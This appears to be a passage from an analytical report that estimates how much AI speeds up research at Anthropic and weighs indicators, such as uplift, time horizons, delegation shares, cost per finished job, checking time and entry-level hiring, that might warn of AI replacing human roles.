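Kwa estimated how much more each researcher gets done. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's estimate.

Kwa assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

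output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of M and the other work doesn't change, researcher uplift is

U = M^β.

With half the time spent coding and eight times as much code, U = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa tried other values and found that they hardly change the result once the amount of code is known. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. Producing eight times as much code would then require coding to become far more than eight times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily substitute for other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

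| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly luck. The elasticity has almost no effect on the uplift when code has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that. With 20 times as much code, the uplift would be 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 1. The result also depends heavily on β, which Kwa is unsure about. The uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

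Kwa also argues that the other work can't be a strict bottleneck. If it were, the elasticity would be zero, and useful code could at most double, like the researcher's total output (see the section on uplift), but Anthropic's code grew eightfold. An elasticity of 0.3 is possible in theory, but coding would have to be 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible.

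This argument works only if the extra code is useful. People could write eight times as much code but only double the amount that is useful. Kwa lists several reasons why new code might be worth less than old code.

Verbosity may explain part of the increase, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 leaves a factor of 4.4, which lowers the uplift to about 2.1. But verbosity can't explain the whole rise. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters.

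Some of the new code may also come from Cadillac tasks, which nobody would do by hand. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. People may also code too much with AI because they enjoy it. One commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often. However, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

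Kwa estimates about 2.5. A figure around 2 or 3 seems fair for mid-2026, but it depends more on the quality of the code than on anything in the equations. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they keep using.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling researchers' output

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and AI that helps them write code doesn't give them more of it. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

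pace of research = U^0.55 × K^0.45,

where U is researcher uplift and K is the amount of computing power relative to the starting point. If K stays at 1, doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. An uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, which is why Kwa's estimate could be right in the spring of 2026 while Anthropic still denied a doubling.

In Kwa's model, an uplift of 3.5 from coding alone requires about 12.4 times as much code. Researchers still do all their other work by hand, and what used to be 40 hours of work would take them nearly 22. So research would go twice as fast before AI had removed half of the researchers' original work.

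Computing power is growing too. If it grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast (2 × 8^0.45), but AI would account for only a factor of 2. Under a threshold that counts only AI's contribution, this would be a doubling with or without the extra computing power.

Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities, which depend on the computing power used for training as well as on research, so Cotra concludes that the necessary uplift is larger still. In the example above, effective scale has to grow 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to provide a 27-fold gain instead of a threefold one. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms must improve at three times the old rate. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling that rate takes an uplift of 3²,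 or 9. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

Enough AI help to double the pace of research may not sustain that pace for long. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and at twice the pace they run out of them sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new rate. Cotra roughly guesses that uplift at Anthropic is now about 10, and staff there informally report about 12.

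The staff's reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing an earlier figure of 4 without making clear what it meant or how carefully the company had collected it. The larger figure has the same problem, and Cadillac tasks may also inflate it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of who does the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the result in September. Within about half a year, Anthropic had eight times as much code per person, staff who reported a twelvefold uplift, capabilities improving about twice as fast and a model leading roughly a quarter of the research. Treating any one of these figures as the degree of automation could greatly overstate or understate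 it.

### Choosing which experiments to run

If AI writes the code and runs the experiments, the remaining human task may be deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Either an AI or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. This design separates judgement from coding speed.

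Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, so it needed about 43% as much for the same result. AI models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, AI would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

Choosing experiments better also eases the shortage of computing power, which faster coding can't do. If a whole laboratory could use its computers 2.3 times as efficiently, research would be almost 1.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, with no other help from AI. To double the pace, AI would then need to multiply researchers' labour by 1.8 instead of 3.5.

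A laboratory probably can't gain that much yet, because someone had already chosen the eight problems, and choosing a research direction for the next year is a different task from choosing the next experiment. Models also failed METR's test of designing new evaluations. Still, *TasteVal* weakens the idea that research judgement as a whole will protect the role. Models already seem able to make some of those judgements, and the rest are harder to test.

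### When AI research might no longer need people

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

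| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods start from Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts would be. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

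Under this definition, AI could also become a superhuman researcher before it replaces human researchers. The threshold is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI without any human researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI, which is parity in Cotra's terms. People working with the AI could still add a great deal at that point, as they did in correspondence chess long after programs had overtaken them.

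Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

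Much of the gap between such forecasts could come from different assumptions about how well extra research labour makes up for limited computing power. Greenblatt's rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. The table compares this with 0.5, using the same weights and amount of computing power.

| Researcher uplift | Pace of research, elasticity 1 | Pace of research, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
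| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |

A doubling of the pace fits both columns. If the elasticity is 1, a doubling means that uplift is about 3.5 and that research will keep accelerating as AI improves. If the elasticity is 0.5, it means that uplift is already about 11, close to what Anthropic's staff report, and that even replacing researchers completely would add only another 10% or so until the company got more computers or used them better. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours the higher elasticity. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

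## How much warning the indicators give

Anthropic's staff can watch AI take over more of their own research, but people in most other roles have to rely on published figures. A figure gives useful warning if it changes before employers switch to AI, but not so early that people learn to ignore it. It also has to keep changing as AI improves. Once every new model scores near 100% on a test, the test can't show how close the next model is to doing the whole job.

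| Indicator | When it moves | Where it stops being informative |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | Years or decades before the switch | It can approach 100% while people still do most of the work |
| Uplift | Before the switch | Nobody is left to work without AI |
| Time horizon | Before the switch | The testers run out of long tasks |
| Unaided project completion | Before and during the switch | Near 100%, or earlier if the role involves more than projects |
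| Share of AI use that people delegate | Before and during the switch | It leaves out work that people do without AI |
| Cost per finished job | Shortly before the switch | It keeps falling after the switch |
| Time spent checking | Rises before the switch, then falls | People run out of hours to check |
| Entry-level hiring | Early in the switch | At zero |

### Exposure scores and the forecast of 2013

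The most famous exposure score is old enough to compare with what has happened since. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They and other machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest, based on O*NET data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needs. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two.

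Thirteen years later, far fewer than 47% of those jobs have disappeared. American payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to almost 160 million in 2025. Results for individual occupations are mixed. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 98% for bank tellers and 94% for accountants and auditors. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of tellers fell by about a third over the following decade, while the number of accountants and auditors grew by about a fifth.

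Strictly speaking, employment figures can't refute the forecast, because Frey and Osborne estimated what computers would be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear. It is fairer to judge their ranking, which gave software developers and writers only about a 4% probability of being automatable. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues rated writers among the occupations most exposed to language models. Readers who took the 47% as a forecast of lost jobs expected too many losses too soon, but the scores for developers and writers badly underestimated what AI would learn to do with text and code.

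Timing is just as hard to predict from newer scores. *The Entry Point Is Closing*, a newsletter article, says AI could in theory handle 94% of the tasks of software and technical workers, but Anthropic's usage data show it covering 33%. The article treats the gap as a countdown, and its figure for coverage two years earlier, about 5%, is a guess. City AM's *Anthropic*, a news report on the company's labour market research, says the gap may last for years because of legal constraints, technical integration and the need for human oversight. One measurement and one guess are not enough to establish a trend, so the 94% figure can't be used to predict when the gap will close.

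### Uplift and time horizons

Estimates of uplift can differ so much that they barely narrow down how much of a job AI does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd compared two figures for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in spring 2026. Anthropic's researchers reported an average uplift of 4, while Ryan Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. By the basic uplift formula, an uplift of 4 means AI has removed 75% of the researchers' old working time, and 1.6 means 37.5%.

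Another question in the same survey gave an earlier signal. It was about replacement itself, which no estimate of uplift can establish. One of 18 researchers thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its supporting software. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier. But the sample was very small, and Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents.

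Measuring time horizons requires no comparison group, but it does require tasks long enough to test the latest models, and these are in short supply. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original measurement took people eight hours or less. By spring, Todd estimated Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at around 40 hours, while the longest task in the collection took 30 hours. METR added longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

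Publication delays also shorten the warning. METR says it may not have a measurement for some time after a model's release and may skip some models. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a measurement published 3.6 months late gives half the current figure.

The trend has predicted progress on longer technical tasks well, since horizons have kept growing at least as fast as the early data implied. It has no track record of predicting effects on jobs, because nobody has yet matched a particular horizon to the end of a particular role. An average over many kinds of work could also mislead people in any one of them. Murray reports that in the MIT worker ratings, AI succeeded at fewer than half of text-based legal tasks but more than 70% of text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

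### Partly finished and fully finished work

Tests of finished work are closer to what an employer needs, but a strict pass mark can hide progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a detailed marking scheme. In Epoch's November tests, even newer models failed to meet its standard for employees.

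Partial credit rises first. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements and the AI meets each of them independently.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average score | Reports that meet all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |

From each row to the next, the average score rises by 15 points, but the completion rate rises by 10 points in the first step and 49 in the second. Someone who tracked only completed reports would see little progress until the AI was already good at every part of them, while someone who tracked only the average would think the AI could nearly do the whole job when the score reached 80%. Tracking both gives more warning than tracking either alone.

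Hong and colleagues also explain why scores on ordinary benchmarks rise before economic effects appear. Test designers often base the difficulty on what earlier AI could do rather than on what people can do, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train their models for the test. Testing on real assignments reduces these problems but takes graders much more work.

### How much work people delegate

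The Anthropic Economic Index, last updated in June 2026, uses conversations with Claude to track whether people collaborate with the model or delegate work to it. It covers hundreds of occupations and every American state. *What's really taking white collar jobs*, a newsletter article on the first edition, reports that people collaborated more often than they delegated. They used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters in only 4%.

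One result supports using delegation as a warning sign. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that slower growth in young people's employment was linked to delegating tasks to AI, but not to collaborating with it. This makes delegation more informative than total AI use, which rises both when AI assists workers and when it replaces them.

The share of tasks that people delegate to AI can still fall while their use of AI grows. If people bring 100 tasks to an AI and delegate 60, the share is 60%. If they then start collaborating with it on another 50, harder tasks, the share falls to 40%, although they delegate as much as before. The index also doesn't cover work done after the conversation ends. If a lawyer asks for a contract, copies it into another program and spends two hours correcting it, the task still counts as delegated.

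Delegation is therefore best seen as one stage between exposure and unsupervised work. The table lists the two figures for software and technical workers, followed by two invented ones.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do or speed up the task | | 94% |
| People use AI for it | about a third | 33% |
| They delegate it | half (assumed) | 16.5% |
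| Nobody checks the result | a quarter (assumed) | about 4% |

The same occupation could thus have an exposure score of 94% and an unsupervised share of 4%. The figure in the last row would be the most informative about replacement, but it depends entirely on assumptions.

### Cost per finished job

The cost of a finished job includes the cost of checking it. Todd gives the example of an hour-long coding task that costs $0.30 with AI and $30 with a person. Twenty minutes of checking at $30 an hour would raise the AI's cost to $10.30.

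Failures add to the cost as well. A client who lets AI try first, and pays a freelancer to redo the failures, saves money if

cost of one attempt + cost of checking it < completion rate × freelancer's price.

The table gives a rough calculation based on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects are worth about $600 on average. It assumes that a client spends $50 checking each attempt, that every AI uses its whole budget, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit as Fable 5.

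| AI | Completion rate | Cost per acceptable project | Average cost if a freelancer redoes failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | $1,205 | $650 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% | $1,242 | $703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $484 | $552 |

A freelancer alone costs $600. If an AI attempt costs $150 and checking the result costs $50, trying AI first saves money once the completion rate passes 33%. The rate passed that level between July and November. The AI still fails at most projects, so a client looking only at completion rates might think it is far from useful.

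The calculation favors the AI because it values every success at $600, although the projects AI can do may be the cheaper ones. It also ignores the delay when a freelancer has to start again. Still, cost per finished job is one of the few indicators with a natural threshold, because an employer can compare it directly with the cost of hiring a person.

### Time spent checking

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that has reorganised much of its work around AI. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention had become the bottleneck, so employees built tools to monitor the agents' work.

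These figures show why hours of checking are hard to interpret. Suppose an employee can spare ten hours a week to read the agents' output, and that output doubles twice.

| Hours needed to read everything | Hours spent reading | Share of the output read |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

The share of output that goes unread has risen from half to seven-eighths, but a time sheet would show no change. The rise could mean that the AI has become reliable enough to work alone, or that people have stopped checking work that still needs it. To tell which, a firm has to record the rate of mistakes it discovers later. If that rate stays the same as the unread share rises, the AI needs less supervision. If the rate goes up, the firm has handed over the work too early and may have to take some of it back.

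### Entry-level hiring

Hiring is the only indicator in the table that directly measures employers' staffing decisions. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring, and that its hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgement over technical expertise.

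Wilmers and colleagues suggest that a company at the frontier of AI use may show what others will do later. But it may also be a poor guide, because it can get help from the people who built the model and its staff are unusually willing to change how they work. All 58 companies were also customers, so the interviews can't show how common reduced hiring is among employers in general.

In past cases, such as that of telephone operators, hiring fell before total employment did. But firms also hire fewer beginners when AI merely makes experienced workers faster, or when the economy slows, so a fall in hiring doesn't show whether a role will shrink or disappear. If a firm keeps hiring normally until its AI is ready and then closes the whole department, hiring gives no warning.

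### How forecasts have done

People who forecast AI's abilities have mostly underestimated them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

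| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
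| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in a 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd expected more progress than most people did and still underestimated it. One reason was that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it.

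Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The median was much too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). The errors Todd found were also underestimates.

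The last row of Todd's table differs from the rest because forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right that employment would hardly change by now. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's 47% overestimated job losses. If a forecaster expects AI to improve too slowly and employers to act on each improvement too quickly, the two errors partly cancel out. The predicted date for the loss of a job may then look accurate even though both assumptions were wrong. It is safer to forecast ability and adoption separately, and to say which of the two a figure describes.

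### Projecting the Remote Labor Index

Todd also admits misjudging low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller. A logistic curve accounts for this because the odds of success along it (successes divided by failures) grow by the same percentage every month.

On the Remote Labor Index, the best completion rate rose from 2.5% at the end of October 2025 to 41.3% on 9 November 2026, about 12.5 months later. The odds therefore rose from 0.026 to 0.704, a factor of 27, which means that they doubled every 2.6 months. In natural logarithms,

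log-odds of success = −3.66 + 0.265 × months since the end of October 2025.

The log-odds are 2.20 at a completion rate of 90% and 4.60 at 99%. From −0.35 in November 2026, they would reach the 90% level in (2.20 + 0.35) / 0.265 = 9.6 months and the 99% level in 18.7 months.

A client who needs ten acceptable projects in a row would notice a later and steeper change. The table again assumes that failures are independent.

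| Date on the curve | One project succeeds | Ten in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| May 2027 | 79% | 10% |
| August 2027 | 90% | 35% |
| May 2028 | 99% | 90% |

The completion rate almost doubles between November and May, but the client who needs ten completions in a row still gets them only one time in ten. Most of that client's improvement comes in the following year, when the completion rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

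### What could break the forecast

Curves of different shapes can fit the same two scores, and a third score helps a little in choosing between them. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026) dates the 16.1% result to 1 July 2026. The table compares what four assumptions, each fitted to the same first and last scores, would have predicted for July.

| Assumption | Prediction for July 2026 | 90% reached | 99% reached |
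|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of success grow steadily | 18% | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| The odds grow steadily, but AI can never do a tenth of the projects | 18% | Never | Never |
| Half the projects are much harder than the other half | 24% | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| The failure rate falls steadily | 30% | Mid-2030 | Early 2035 |

In the third row, the AI now completes 80% of the easier projects and about 3% of the harder ones, and the odds of completion grow at the same rate for both. The July result fits the first two rows best and makes a steady fall in the failure rate unlikely. The most important uncertainty for replacement is whether some projects will stay out of reach. The data so far can't settle this, because a ceiling on the completion rate makes almost no difference to the results until AI gets close to it.

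The July score is also somewhat uncertain. 新智元 reports that American export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

The scores also come from different models with different budgets and supporting software. Part of the rise between October and July came from adding the second AI agent that acted as a demanding client, which is a one-time gain. The curve follows the best model at each date. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% when Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which puts it almost four months behind on the curve, so a firm that can't use the leading supplier would switch later.

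The projects that clients hire freelancers for will probably change. Freelancers completed the ones in the index before current models existed, and clients now ask for other things. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the hiring site Upwork, found shifting demand for freelance work, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. If clients do the simple projects with AI and hire freelancers for larger ones, the index could reach 99% on the old projects while freelancers still had plenty of new work. OpenAI and Upwork have an interest in that conclusion, but bank tellers' work changed in a similar way after cash machines arrived.

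Finally, a completion rate doesn't determine when clients switch. A client who can tolerate failures already saves money by trying AI first, according to the cost rule above. One who needs ten successes in a row might wait until 2028, and one for whom AI's mistakes would be very expensive might wait longer. Failures may also cluster by type of project. A freelancer who does only the kind of project that AI always completes could lose every client this winter, while one with a different speciality might lose none until the curve is nearly flat.

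### The combination that would reveal a switch

Four measurements of the same role could together show whether AI is improving that role or is about to end it, although no single indicator can.

The first indicator is the remaining human contribution, which testers would measure on a fixed set of real assignments from the role, repeating the test with each new generation of models. The second is the cost per accepted job, including the cost of checking work and redoing failures, compared with the cost of employing a person. The third is the share of AI output that firms use without reading, and the mistakes they find later. The fourth is entry-level hiring, which shows whether employers are acting on what they have learned.

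If the human contribution is close to 1 but AI still costs more than a person, the role may last until the price of AI next falls. If AI is cheaper but people still contribute a lot, firms have reason to reorganise the role rather than end it. If people add almost nothing, AI is cheaper, and firms leave more of its output unread without finding more mistakes, then little keeps the person in the role except law, custom or the effort of reorganising. A fall in hiring under those conditions is much stronger evidence that the role is being replaced than a fall in hiring alone.

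When a law or payment rule protects a role, such as the radiologist's, the warning would come from a proposed change to that law or rule, or from a certificate like the one Vara obtained in Europe.

Of the four measurements, only hiring has a regular public series. The Remote Labor Index allows estimates of cost per accepted project, but they depend on budget limits and guesses about checking. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read all the agents' output at one company, but that doesn't show what people left unread or what went wrong afterwards. Nobody publishes figures over time for the remaining human contribution to a whole occupation. Nobody counts the firms that are quietly running AI alongside their staff to see whether they could do without the staff, although such trials would probably be the last sign before a sudden switch.

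The missing test of human contribution would be affordable. One test of 50 assignments, each taking a person with AI eight hours, would require 400 hours of work and cost $40,000 at $100 an hour. Testing 20 occupations every quarter would cost about $3.2 million a year, plus the AI's running costs and the graders' time. With 50 assignments, a completion rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. At the recent pace of the Remote Labor Index, AI would go from 50% to 69% in three months, so a test of this size could detect one quarter's progress.
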